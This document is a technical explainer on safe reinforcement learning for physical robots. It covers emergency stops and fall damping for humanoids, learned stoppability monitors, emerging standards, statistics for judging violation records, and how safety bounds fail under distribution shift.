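Most machinery is safe once it has lost power and come to rest, with no need for software to keep it safe, but a walking humanoid that loses power falls over. Prather and Keller warn that it could trap whatever is underneath, including a toddler or an elderly person. A 66 kg robot whose centre of mass drops by half a metre releases about 320 joules, roughly 130 times the energy of the carriage at top speed.

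Ding and colleagues call the resulting problem the *fail-passive gap*. In the Siemens example, contactors complete the stop by removing power, but the humanoid cell has none. When the light curtain or the button triggers, a radio message reaches an ordinary computer on the robot, and the walking controller brings the robot to a balanced stand. The team could calculate failure rates for the curtain and the safety controller using established methods, but nobody has a failure rate for the walking controller. They therefore claim no performance level for the complete stop.

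They tentatively compare the balanced stand to a category 1 stop. By the definitions above, it looks closer to category 2, because the robot needs power for as long as it stands. The robot can still fall after the stop if the software crashes, a sensor drops out or somebody pushes it too hard.

A walking robot can tip over if its controller halts the legs too abruptly. With both feet on the ground it can slow down quickly, but in the middle of a step it usually has to place its foot first. The stopping time therefore depends on when in the stride the command arrives, and the safety distance has to allow for the longest stopping time.

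In *damping*, each motor resists its joint's motion with a torque proportional to the joint's speed, so the robot sinks more slowly than it would with no torque. The drives can do this without a balance controller. The emergency button on Rainbow Robotics' RBQ puts every joint into high damping, while a separate button in its app cuts the motor power. The company warns that the legs don't lock when the power is off and that the robot can slide or roll on a slope or a slippery floor. Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety* describes a commercial system that uses damping in the drives of up to 30 joints to make an unavoidable fall slower and guided. A damped robot still falls, however, and may land on someone.

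Another approach is to train the robot to fall with less damage to itself. *SafeFall* (2025) used failures of a humanoid's ordinary policy to train a fall predictor and a protective policy, with a model of which parts of the robot break most easily. This can reduce the owner's repair costs, but a fall that spares the robot's head and hands may still injure a bystander.

### Learning when and how to stop

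Many humanoids respond to every emergency stop with the same fixed manoeuvre, whether or not it can succeed from the robot's current position. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) replaces this manoeuvre with a learned stop policy and a check on whether stopping is feasible. It treats the stop as a *reach-avoid* problem, in which the robot must reach a safe standstill and avoid failure on the way.

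The safety critic in the previous section covers only the "avoid" half. The usual calculation for both halves adds a second measure, g(s), which is positive until the robot has reached a safe standstill and zero or less once it has. With h(s) as the measure of harm and s′ as the next state, the value is

V(s) = max{ h(s), min( g(s), min over a of V(s′) ) }

If V is zero or less, some sequence of actions can stop the robot before it crosses a limit. For the carriage at 0.90 m, V is zero or less at 0.5 m/s and positive at 1 m/s, which matches the earlier stopping calculation. For a humanoid, a network has to learn V.

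Safe-Stop combines two estimates. One network predicts how likely the stop policy is to succeed, based on its recorded outcomes. The other learns a reach-avoid value from the robot's physical state. The robot attempts the stop only if both estimates indicate that it is feasible, and otherwise switches to damping. Neither the estimators nor the stop policy depends on what the robot was doing before the stop, and the method transferred to a range of tasks without retraining.

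Requiring both networks to agree makes wrong approvals rarer but wrong rejections more common. Suppose each network wrongly approves 5% of the states from which the stop will fail. If their errors are independent, both will approve only 0.25% of those states. But if each also wrongly rejects 5% of the states from which the robot could stop, at least one will reject nearly 10% of them, and the robot will go down when it could have stayed standing. Two networks that use the same simulator or the same sensors are likely to make some of the same mistakes, which would weaken the benefit.

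*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately a network can predict whether a robot will stop safely. A G1 humanoid picked up an object from a conveyor, carried it away and put it down. The researchers replayed states from these runs in a simulator, triggered a fixed stop policy from each and recorded whether the robot reached a stable stance without a fall or collision. They then trained a network to predict the result. Most failures happened when the stop was triggered while the robot was picking up or placing the object, and its arms struck something.

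Since most states in a normal run are easy to stop from, the team sampled more densely where the network made errors. Trained on about 7,300 labelled states chosen this way, the network recognised 87.9% of the unstoppable ones in simulation. A network trained on about as many evenly spaced states recognised 78.3%, probably in part because those states came from fewer runs. Evenly spaced sampling of the 54 runs used for the first network gave 89.2%, but needed 12,564 states.

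On five new runs by the real robot, the network identified 94.1% of the unstoppable states but wrongly flagged 30.0% of the stoppable ones. The correct labels came from simulated stops starting in the recorded states, so the test doesn't show how often a real stop would succeed. In a separate simulation, raising the ground friction reduced the share of unstoppable states that a network recognised from 88.8% to 74.7%. The feet gripped the floor when the robot braked, which tipped it over in ways missing from the training data.

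### Can a fail-safe depend on learning?

One objection to a learned stop is that a fail-safe is meant to protect against errors in learning, and the stop policy is itself learned. If the walking policy fails on a slippery floor, the stop policy may fail there too. Both use the same joints and often the same sensors and computer, so one fault can disable both.

A learned stop policy has one narrow task and doesn't change while the robot explores, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a policy that is still learning. A humanoid in the middle of a step would otherwise fall, so a stop policy that usually succeeds may prevent many falls. Safe-Stop's last resort, damping, needs no learned controller, although a learned check decides when to use it.

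That reply supports using a learned stop as an extra layer, but it doesn't give a failure rate. Sun and colleagues argue that their network can meet safety integrity level 2 because its strictest setting recognised 99.38% of unstoppable states in simulation. The Doosan protective stop has the same rating, which comes from a parallel set of standards. A success rate of 99% would fit that level for a function the robot needs at most once a year, but a function in frequent use must have fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. If the robot entered an unstoppable state once an hour, missing 0.62% of them would exceed that limit by a factor of about 6,000. The strictest setting also wrongly rejected 38% of the stoppable states.

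Ding and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, are more cautious in a later study. They accept that a learned monitor can reduce the risk but say that it does not by itself provide the evidence needed for certification. Their reading of the results seems the better one.

For an arm or a carriage, the objection is decisive because a brake can stop it without any learning. For a balancing robot in training, a support frame often removes the dilemma. If the frame's ropes can hold the robot, cutting the power leaves it hanging, so the simple, certifiable stop is safe again. Without a frame, it makes sense to first keep people farther away than the robot could travel or fall, then let the learned stop try to keep it standing, and have the drives apply damping if that stop or its computer fails.

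### Standards and law

No published ISO standard yet specifies how a balancing industrial robot should stop. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025, but Ding and colleagues note that it assumes a robot is safe without power. According to *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, a notice from the British standards body BSI, ISO 10218 also leaves out the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots.

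ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including four-legged ones. ISO lists it at stage 30.20, which means the committee has begun consulting on a draft. Further rounds of voting normally follow before publication. The draft excludes robots in homes and public settings, and robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely. A second part will cover installing the robots for particular tasks.

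In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery will replace the existing directive on 20 January 2027. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), summarising a guide for buyers, reports that none of the five ISO texts the guide examined for humanoids and legged robots had yet been published. Manufacturers will have to show that their machines comply before there is a finished standard describing how a walking humanoid can do so. The applicable rules also depend on the robot's use, so the same humanoid may face different requirements on a production line and in a service job.

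China has moved faster on technical requirements. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the national market regulator has approved six standards. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), they take effect on 1 April 2027 and recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. At that speed, a humanoid that takes 1.27 s to stop travels at most 0.64 m, but slowing down does little to reduce the energy of a fall. The standards also require the robot to measure its joints and posture at least 200 times a second and to calculate whole-body movements at least every 20 ms. These figures help limit the reaction delay, but they don't specify what the robot should do when somebody presses the stop button.

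More rules are likely to follow. In August 2026, China's industry ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including some on safety governance (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026).

Until such standards apply, companies are largely free to decide how much work to put into an emergency stop. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, filed a US lawsuit against the company in November 2025. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, Kalil's blog post about the complaint, describes an allegation that Figure AI dropped a certification for its emergency stop. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports Gruendel's claim that the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. Figure AI says it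 dismissed him for poor performance, according to Ngo's *Engineer says he was fired after warning* (2025).

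## Running a training session on a real robot and judging its record

The safety margins so far depend on assumed values, such as the carriage's 60 ms reaction delay and its braking deceleration of 4 m/s². An engineer has to check these on the machine before a policy controls the motor. Training then produces a log of *trips* (occasions when a threshold, filter or stop acted) and of any violations those safeguards did not prevent. Someone has to interpret that log before giving the robot more speed or room.

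### Testing the stops without the policy

A short script can drive the carriage towards a threshold at a fixed speed while the policy is disconnected. For these tests, the engineer moves the threshold to the centre of the rail so that an operator has about 0.8 seconds to press the emergency stop if the automatic stop fails.

Testing at two speeds makes it possible to calculate the delay and the braking deceleration separately. Suppose the carriage needs 0.071 m to stop from 0.5 m/s and 0.205 m from 1 m/s. Doubling the speed doubles the distance covered during the delay but quadruples the braking distance, so the two results give both values. The deceleration is 4 m/s², as assumed, but the delay is 80 ms instead of 60 ms. With the threshold back at 0.80 m, a carriage moving at 1 m/s would have hit the end stop at 0.2 m/s.

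The engineer should test each stop separately by freezing the control program to trigger the watchdog, blocking the light curtain, pressing the emergency button and cutting the power to check the brake. The training log is also worth checking after each test, since it should record an operator's halt as a truncation and a crossed threshold as a termination.

Repeated tests find wiring mistakes and wrong settings, but they can't show that the failure rate is low. If a button works in 30 out of 30 tests, its failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level.

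The policy should also pass its tests in simulation before it runs on the real robot. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes extensive tests in simulation, including in situations the policies had not been trained for. Occasionally a policy passed every test and still misbehaved on the real robot. Simple checks for self-collision and for excessive power, torque or acceleration then shut the robot down.

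### From the first actions to a rule for halting

Limiting how far each command can move the robot keeps its first mistakes small. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced AutoSERL, let each command move the hand at most 1 cm along each axis on a Franka arm and 0.5 cm on a UR5. While the Franka arm learned to insert a plug, its hand could move no more than 3 cm sideways from its starting position.

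The actions should also be smooth. Making each random variation last for several steps helps, as does passing the commands through a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes. A simple filter with a cutoff of about 5 Hz delays slow movements by roughly 30 ms. The carriage has only 15 ms to spare at its 0.80 m threshold, so the braking command has to bypass the filter.

For every trip, the log should record the time, the bound that triggered it, the sensor reading, the robot's speed, the policy version, and both the action the policy proposed and the one the robot executed. The cause needs a separate entry, because a trip at 0.80 m could come from exploration noise, a bad policy update or a slipping encoder, and each needs a different repair. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends finding the root cause of every human intervention and checking samples of the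 data during collection. During the team's round-the-clock experiments, for example, the ceiling lights switched off automatically for part of the night, leaving the camera images too dark to use.

Resets take up much of a session. In the hardware trials of ROGER, a method that adjusts penalty weights to the robot's state, Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong had the robot wait three seconds after each episode so that someone could pause the program and turn the robot around. The waits alone took up 15 minutes of the 300-episode session, which lasted almost an hour.

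Software can handle some resets. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it guided the arm back towards a demonstrated path whenever the arm strayed. If the arm made less than 5 mm of progress in 20 steps while close to its target, the software moved it back to a safe point and replayed that part of the demonstration. When the team removed this recovery step but kept the guidance, the arm learned two insertion tasks less well than with no guidance. The guidance could lead the arm into positions it couldn't easily get out of.

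An engineer who starts with tight limits will want to widen them, but an hour without trips is weak evidence for doing so, because the stops have not acted at the speeds the policy now reaches. Suppose the carriage starts with thresholds at ±0.60 m. Before moving them to ±0.70 m, the engineer needs an explanation for each trip so far and measured stops from the policy's highest speed, the longest of which fits comfortably into the 0.30 m that would remain. Changing one limit at a time makes it easier to find the cause of any new kind of trip.

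The alternative is to keep the limits fixed. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, chose the thresholds for their safety software from 50 successful and 50 failed trials, then left them unchanged throughout training. On their hardware task, inserting a USB plug, raising or lowering both thresholds by 20% changed the success rate by less than 5%. Fixed limits also make the record easier to interpret, because violations early and late in training are judged by the same thresholds.

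The rules for halting should be in writing before the session starts. After two good hours, it is tempting to explain away a strange trip. For the carriage, they might look like this:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Contact with an end stop | Halt and inspect the hardware |
| A stop from full speed that takes more than 0.185 m | Halt and measure the delay and braking again |
| A trip with no known cause | Halt until someone finds the cause |
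| Missing or frozen sensor readings | Halt and test the sensor |
| More than five trips in ten minutes | Go back to smaller actions |

The plan should also set a finishing time. If the team stops whenever the results look good, the record will make the robot look better than it is.

### The Minitaur study

Ha, Xu and colleagues describe an early example of a carefully planned session in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020). They trained the Minitaur, a four-legged robot that weighs about 7 kg. In an earlier study, *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the same type of robot learned to walk in two hours, but a person had to reset it more than a hundred times. Ha and colleagues wanted their robot to learn almost unattended, so they had to keep it upright and inside its training area.

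They limited the body's pitch to 15 degrees and its roll to 30 degrees. At each step, the program calculated the distance to the nearer limit:

f = min(15° − |pitch|, 30° − |roll|)

At 10 degrees of pitch and 10 degrees of roll, f is 5 degrees, and it is negative beyond either limit. The algorithm maximised the walking reward plus λ times f, where λ is a learned Lagrange multiplier. While λ is above zero, staying level increases this total even inside the limits, so training discourages tilting before the robot crosses one.

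To keep the robot in its area, the team trained a separate policy for each direction. Before every episode, the program located the centre of the area and chose the policy meant to walk towards it. This worked surprisingly early, because after 10 to 20 episodes the robot could usually move at least a centimetre in the right direction. Simply alternating between the policies could have let the robot gradually drift out, since it might learn one direction faster than the other.

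If the robot was near the boundary and still heading towards it, the program ended the episode. It treated this as a truncation and still counted the estimated future reward, because the episode had ended for lack of floor space rather than a fault in the walking.

To protect the hardware, the team also used low controller gains and put a 5 Hz filter on the motor commands to reduce wear. The power and data cables kept tangling in the legs, so the team hung them from a rod, 2.5 m above the floor, that swung round to follow the robot. After a fall, a hand-designed controller stood the robot up again, which took more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole episode.

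The table gives the results for learning to walk forwards and backwards.

| Surface | Training area | Time | Manual resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 5 × 2 m | 1.5 hours | None in two runs, two in the third |
| Memory-foam mattress | 1.85 × 1.3 m | 5.5 hours | 20 to 30 |
| Rubber doormats | 2.4 × 2.4 m | 4.5 hours | 20 to 30 |

Both resets on flat ground happened when the robot got stuck in a corner. Ha and colleagues attribute the higher reset counts on the other surfaces largely to the smaller areas. The robot collected about 120,000 steps of data on flat ground, which is only 40 minutes of movement at roughly 50 steps a second. Standing up and other pauses therefore probably took more than half of the session.

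A run with no manual resets may still have included many falls, because the Minitaur could stand up again without anyone touching it. The team measured the effect of the tilt limits on falls in simulation, with five training runs for each version. Without a safety term, the robot fell more than 100 times while learning. It fell about 40 times with the learned multiplier, and even less often with the best fixed weight, which was 1. A fixed weight of 100 led to a poor reward.

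Searching for the best weight on hardware would have caused more falls, and the multiplier made that search unnecessary. If the robot takes 12 seconds to stand up after each fall, 60 fewer falls would also save 12 minutes.

### Boxes and pedals for robot arms

An arm bolted to a table can't fall over or walk away, so its sessions depend more on a workspace limit and a watchful operator. Yin and colleagues trained a Franka arm with a LEAP Hand, a robot hand with 16 motorised joints, to pick up objects and open a drawer. Their workspace box spanned the 1st to the 99th percentile of the positions recorded under human control along each axis, plus 2 cm at each end. The box for picking up a cube measured 30 × 24 × 29 cm. Leaving out the most extreme positions prevents one clumsy movement by the operator from enlarging the box. But the 2 cm margin is fixed and isn't based on how far the arm travels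 while stopping, so it offers little protection if something solid stands just outside the box.

The arm used *impedance control*, which makes it behave like a spring and damper around its target position, so it gives way on contact. It received a new target 20 times a second. A policy trained on 15 to 30 human demonstrations provided the basic movement, and reinforcement learning added only small corrections. For the hand, the corrections combined three coordinated finger movements, because random changes to 16 separate joints mostly spoiled the grasp.

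One operator supervised all the training and used a foot pedal to take over when the arm was about to leave the box, or when the hand had dropped the object or was losing its grip. The operator released the pedal as soon as the problem was over. A network learned from these interventions to predict when the operator was about to take over, and the training steered the policy away from states where the network predicted a takeover. The team kept this prediction out of the reward because it reflects the operator's habits as well as real danger.

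By the end of training on the drawer task, the operator controlled 1.8% of the steps, versus 11.3% without the prediction. The operator knew which version was running, and each version had only one training run per task, so this comparison is open to bias. The final tests are better evidence. The team disabled the pedal, left the operator only an emergency stop, and counted drops, timeouts and exits from the box as failures. The arm picked up the cube in 30 of 30 attempts with the prediction and 25 of 30 without it. On the drawer task, it succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts with the prediction and 15 of 20 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

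In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained robot arms with SiLRI, a method that learns from an operator's corrections. They confined the hand's position to a box but did not limit its rotation. The box measured 7 × 11 × 13 cm for inserting a USB plug and 27 × 29 × 28 cm for hanging a decorative knot on a hook.

If the hand can rotate freely, the tool can leave the box even while the wrist stays inside it. Suppose the program checks a point on the wrist, and a tool extends 15 cm below it. Tilting the wrist by 45 degrees swings the tip of the tool about 11 cm sideways without changing the position that the program checks. Liu and colleagues limited rotation to 0.01 radians for their insertion tasks, which would move the same tip by only 1.5 mm. Such a tight limit suits only tasks in which the hand starts at the right angle.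 An engineer who needs more rotation can have the program check that the corners of the tool, as well as the wrist, stay inside the box.

Zhao and colleagues also wrote down when the operator should intervene, but for a different purpose. The operator completes the task in the first three to five episodes. After that, if the arm moves in the wrong direction, the operator lets it explore until time runs out. The operator steps in earlier only if the arm makes the same serious mistake twice in the same place, and gives another full demonstration after five failures in a row. Zhao and colleagues admit nobody can follow these rules strictly.

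An intervention usually means that something was about to go wrong under Yin and colleagues' rule, but under Zhao and colleagues' rule it often means that the arm needed more teaching. Comparing the two intervention rates would therefore be a poor way to judge which arm was safer. Zhao and colleagues measured success, the share of steps under human control and episode length, none of which counts collisions or excessive forces.

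In the SiLRI experiments, an episode counted as successful only if the arm completed it without help. The policies were also tested under disturbance. With SiLRI, the arm hung the knot in all 15 normal trials, but in only about 8 of 15 when someone moved the knot just before the arm grasped it.

### What a violation count covers

A finished policy's success rate does not measure how unsafe its training was. Shithil and Liu measured both on a Franka arm learning to insert a USB plug. They ran three sessions of three hours for each method. Unsafe events included touching forbidden areas of a circuit board and pressing too hard.

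| Method | Unsafe events per session | Success of the finished policy |
|---|---|---|
| No safety software (SERL) | 56 | 71% |
| Penalty for violations (SAC-C) | 37 | 70% |
| Recovery when predicted risk is high (SQRL) | 35 | 68% |
| Recovery when risk or uncertainty is high (SEVI) | 15 | 83% |

The first three methods' finished policies perform similarly, but SERL had about 20 more unsafe events per training session than the other two. SEVI did best on both measures. Its recovery policy also takes over when the safety critic has seen too little similar data to judge an action. SEVI still had about five unsafe events an hour, so it reduces the need for a hardware stop but doesn't replace it.

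Results with overrides on and off also need separate columns. Suppose the carriage finishes a session with 40 trips at its threshold and no contact with the end stops. The policy and override together kept the carriage safe, but the policy tried to cross the threshold 40 times. Without the override, many of those attempts would probably end at an end stop. Liu and colleagues switched off all automatic help for their final tests, in which the arm succeeded in all 50 attempts at each of six tasks. Where a failure in such a test would do damage, the number of trips is the best evidence available from the hardware of how the policy would behave without the override.

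Some failures happen before the session starts, while a recovery controller is being trained. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes training with a controller that had learned by falling. Two versions of it for a simulated two-legged walker fell 586 and 1,027 times while learning. For the Go1, a four-legged robot, a single training run with recovery has 2.8 times fewer falls than one without, even counting the controller's earlier falls. If 40 training runs share the same controller, there are 18 times fewer falls. The larger figure is fair for a team that will reuse the controller, especially if the early falls happened in simulation or in a protective rig.

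A count also depends on what the sensors can detect. When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they followed and for how long. These questions also apply to robots. A program that reads the torque ten times a second will miss a 15 ms peak about 85% of the time.

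Wear can distort comparisons too. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that a grasping policy's success dropped by 5% within 800 grasps because the robot's fingers had worn. If a team tests one method in the morning and another in the afternoon, the second may look worse only because the hardware has worn. Alternating between the methods spreads the wear evenly.

### How much a clean record proves

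Suppose each step has a probability p of a violation, independently of the others. The chance of seeing none in n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is approximately

p = 3 / n

Under the statistical *rule of three*, a record of 25,000 steps without a violation gives an upper limit of 1.2 violations per 10,000 steps, at 95% confidence. A robot running at 50 steps a second takes 180,000 steps an hour, so the limit allows about 22 violations an hour. At that speed, the record covers only 8 minutes and 20 seconds.

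The 3 rises with the number of violations, to 4.7 for one and 7.8 for three. The table applies this calculation to the ROGER simulations, assuming 50 steps a second.

| Method | Violations | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| CRPO | 0 in 25,000 steps | 22 an hour |
| ROGER | 1 in 50,000 steps | 17 an hour |
| Tuned fixed penalty | 3 in 25,000 steps | 56 an hour |

ROGER has a lower limit than CRPO despite its one violation, because its record is twice as long.

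Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong also estimate far smaller violation probabilities, 2 × 10⁻¹² for the fixed penalty and almost the same number, but given as a percentage, for ROGER. If the fixed-penalty figure is the chance per step, a robot taking 50 steps a second would average one violation about every 300 years, yet three occurred in the equivalent of eight minutes. The estimates come from smooth curves fitted to the recorded tilt angles. Far from most of the data, the height of such a curve depends mainly on the smoothing method, so the counts are more reliable.

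The rule of three assumes that the steps are independent, which is rarely true on a robot. The carriage's position hardly changes in 20 ms, and a bad policy update or a loose screw can cause a series of violations. In that case, the number of sessions matters more than the number of steps. The real robot trained with ROGER completed five sessions without falling. If each session counts as one trial, up to 45% of such sessions could still include a fall.

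A policy's violation rate is harder to estimate during training because the policy keeps changing. The rate from a training session is an average over many versions of the policy, most of which no longer exist. To estimate the rate for the finished policy, the team has to stop the learning and start a new count. They have to restart the count after any later change to the policy.

The next table gives the running time without a violation that would support various claims, again at the 95% level.

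| Claim | Running time needed |
|---|---|
| Less than one violation an hour | 3 hours |
| Less than one in an eight-hour day | 24 hours |
| Less than one in a year of continuous running | 3 years |
| Less than one in a million hours | 3 million hours, or about 340 years |

A research team can manage the first two. The last is the failure rate that performance level d requires of a stop function, and demonstrating it would take even a fleet of 1,000 identical robots 125 days of continuous running without a failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability by testing. A policy that is still learning can't be tested this way, because each update creates a new policy with no record of its own. If a robot needs a failure rate that low during training, the evidence has to come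 from a fail-safe that stays the same while the policy changes.

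## How the bounds fail when conditions change

A fail-safe that stays the same can still stop protecting the robot if the robot itself changes. Suppose somebody bolts a 5 kg box to the 5 kg carriage. The motor brakes with the same force as before, but it now has to slow twice the mass, so the deceleration falls from 4 to 2 m/s². From top speed, the carriage needs

d = 1 × 0.06 + 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.31 m

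The 0.80 m threshold leaves the carriage only 0.20 m to stop, so it hits the end stop at about 0.66 m/s. The sensor reading is correct, the stop triggers at 0.80 m and the brakes take hold within 60 ms, but the threshold is too close to the end stop for a carriage this heavy.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions for which engineers built a policy or bound and the conditions in which it is later used.

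### One load, several failures

Penalties and terminations act only during training. Suppose the policy has learned to stop at a target 0.75 m from the centre, and starts braking at 0.565 m when it arrives at top speed. With the box on board, the carriage overshoots the target, crosses the threshold at 0.55 m/s and stops at 0.875 m. During training, that crossing would have brought a penalty or ended the episode, and after enough crossings the policy would have braked earlier. With learning switched off, the carriage overshoots on every trip. Leaving learning on would eventually help, but only after more crossings. If training used a strict termination rule, the policy has also never acted from 0.875 m (the problem of limited state visitation), so its next command may be poor.

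A filter keeps working after training, but it relies on a model. At 0.90 m, the carriage's filter allows 0.69 m/s because its stopping formula uses a deceleration of 4 m/s². When loaded, the carriage can stop in time from that position only if it is moving at 0.52 m/s or less. If the policy commands 0.69 m/s, the filter allows it and the carriage hits the end stop at about 0.49 m/s. A learned safety critic has the same weakness, but its assumption about braking is spread across the weights of a network, so nobody can look it up and correct it.

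The hardware stop fails as described above, whatever its performance level. Moving the thresholds in to ±0.70 m would have almost stopped the carriage in time, since it would then reach the end stop at only 0.2 m/s. The rubber pad works best, because it was not designed to rely on the brakes and is therefore less affected when they weaken. The loaded carriage reaches the pad at 0.72 m/s, and the average force is about 130 N, close to the 125 N that the pad exerts on an empty carriage at full speed.

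The policy, the filter and the threshold fail together because they all use the same value for braking deceleration. Adding another software check that used this value would not help.

### Five kinds of change

The load is a change to the robot's body. Surroundings, sensors and tasks change too, and the move from simulation to hardware can change all of these at once. The table gives one example of each kind of change for a carriage that crosses 0.80 m at full speed.

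| What changes | Example | Distance needed | Distance available | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body | A load doubles the mass | 0.31 m | 0.20 m | 0.66 m/s |
| Surroundings | Someone leaves a clamp on the rail at 0.95 m | 0.185 m | 0.15 m | 0.53 m/s |
| Sensing | The reaction delay grows to 100 ms | 0.225 m | 0.20 m | 0.45 m/s |
| Task | The operator raises the top speed to 1.2 m/s | 0.252 m | 0.20 m | 0.64 m/s |
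| Simulation to hardware | The real brakes manage 3 m/s², not 4 | 0.227 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m/s |

Measurements on real robots are uneven. The clearest example of wear is the grasping robot with the worn fingers, but it concerns the task rather than safety. Motors also heat up over a session, so a bound tuned in the first ten minutes has not been tested on hot motors.

The best evidence on friction comes from simulation. On a floor with more grip, the network that predicts whether a humanoid can stop safely missed more states from which the robot could not. An engineer who tested only slippery floors, expecting them to be more dangerous, would not have found this failure.

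The sensing examples are the two learning algorithms that failed under a longer delay and the robot whose camera images went dark at night.

In the task row, a 20% increase in speed does almost as much harm as doubling the mass, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Sprinting humanoids are an extreme case. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, the winner of the 100 m final for large robots finished in 8.64 seconds, an average of 11.6 m/s. Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026) reports that some robots could not brake after the race and crashed into the safety wall.

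*人型ロボット100メートル走を専門家が解説 なぜ最後は必ず「壁に激突」するのか* (人民網, the People's Daily's Japanese site, 2026) explains why humanoid sprinters crash into the wall at the end of a 100 m race. A sprinting humanoid leans far forwards, so braking hard would pitch it onto its face, and its software prioritises balance over slowing down. A human runner begins to adjust a second or two before the line, but these robots start to slow only after their sensors have detected it. At the winner's average speed, a robot would travel 3.5 m during a 0.3-second delay. Braking would take another 17 m even at the carriage's 4 m/s², which may be more than a running humanoid can manage.

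The teams had accepted this. The time counts once the robot crosses the line, and the organisers had put a soft padded wall behind it, which 人民網 describes as a tolerated, passive way of stopping. The crashes are therefore poor evidence of a safety system failing unexpectedly. They show that a stopping method that works at walking speed may be useless at a sprint, and that a padded wall may not protect the robot, since at least one was carried off on a stretcher.

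### Moving the obstacles

In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) measured how well different bounds hold when the surroundings change. A simulated Unitree Go2 robot had to cross a 15 by 15 m area to a goal, using a laser scanner with a 5 m range to avoid obstacles. The policy chose a speed and turning rate ten times a second, and a separate walking controller, kept fixed during training, moved the legs.

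SAFTER is a filter based on viability. Before each command, it predicts what would happen if the robot began to stop. It checks the predicted clearance for each of 120 laser readings at 20 moments over the next four seconds, and requires the robot to end up at rest with room to spare. If a command fails, the filter applies the smallest correction that makes the command pass. The policy trains with the filter on, as in FAITH.

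Training used five maps with round obstacles. The researchers then tested the finished policies on three new simulated layouts:

- **Low shift** keeps the obstacles in rows but adds more of them and swaps the start and goal areas.
- **Medium shift** has a similar number of obstacles with narrower passages between the rows.
- **High shift** has obstacles of different sizes, one of them square, and even tighter gaps.

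The table gives the share of attempts in which the robot reached its goal. The "present clearance" filter uses the current distance to each obstacle and how fast that distance is shrinking, but doesn't predict a full stop. Both filters stayed on in every test shown.

| Layout | Penalty and termination only | Present-clearance filter | SAFTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training maps | 90% (reached during training) | 90.1% | 99.7% |
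| Low shift | 34.2% | 69.0% | 98.8% |
| Medium shift | 20.8% | 48.4% | 88.6% |
| High shift | 17.4% | 33.8% | 61.4% |
| Real robot, first layout | 10.0% | 56.7% | 73.3% |
| Real robot, second layout | 0% | 16.7% | 76.7% |

The first column is the clearest evidence that learned avoidance may not carry over to new layouts. That policy lost 20 points of reward for every collision or fall, which also ended the episode. It learned the training maps well but failed two times in three on the mildest change of layout. It had only five maps to learn from, so it may have learned routes through those maps more than a general way of avoiding obstacles.

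Cinun and Hu also tested the policies on the training maps with the filters switched off. Success fell from 99.7% to 95.1% for the policy trained with SAFTER and from 90.1% to 76.6% for the one trained with the present-clearance filter. The SAFTER policy had evidently learned to avoid most obstacles without help. But Cinun and Hu did not repeat this test on the new layouts, and the first column shows that success on the training maps can be a poor guide to success elsewhere.

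The theorem that SAFTER keeps the robot safe applies to a simplified robot whose filter acts continuously, so it does not rule out the failures seen with SAFTER switched on. The real filter recalculates ten times a second and checks the predicted stop only at moments 0.2 seconds apart. At 2 m/s, the robot moves 20 cm between corrections. The theorem also assumes that an acceptable correction always exists, which is harder to satisfy in tight gaps. It does not cover moving obstacles, obstacles hidden from the scanner, arbitrary scanner noise or a walking controller that fails to follow its commands.

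SAFTER also relies on a fixed assumption about stopping, like the carriage's 4 m/s². In its model, the commanded speed decays so fast that a robot walking at 2 m/s stops within 25 cm. The filter doesn't use the robot's measured speed, so if a heavy pack made the robot slower to respond to commands, the predicted distance would still be 25 cm. The filter also requires an extra 60 cm of clearance at the end of the predicted stop, which would absorb part of the error.

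Another experiment suggests that avoiding collisions depended heavily on the policy as well as the filter. Training requires calculating how a change in the policy's proposed command changes the filter's output. Cinun and Hu trained a second policy with a crude approximation of this step and ran it with the same filter. On the high-shift layout, failures (collisions, falls and contact with the boundary wall) rose from 38.6% to 93.8%. If the filter had blocked every collision, a worse policy would mostly have got stuck or run out of time, but none of these runs timed out.

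Penalising the policy for each correction also had a mixed effect. Without this penalty, success fell from 98.8% to 95.6% on the low-shift layout but rose from 88.6% to 94.4% on the medium-shift layout and from 61.4% to 76.2% on the high-shift layout. If a robot will keep its filter and work in unfamiliar places, the penalty may discourage the policy from relying on corrections it needs.

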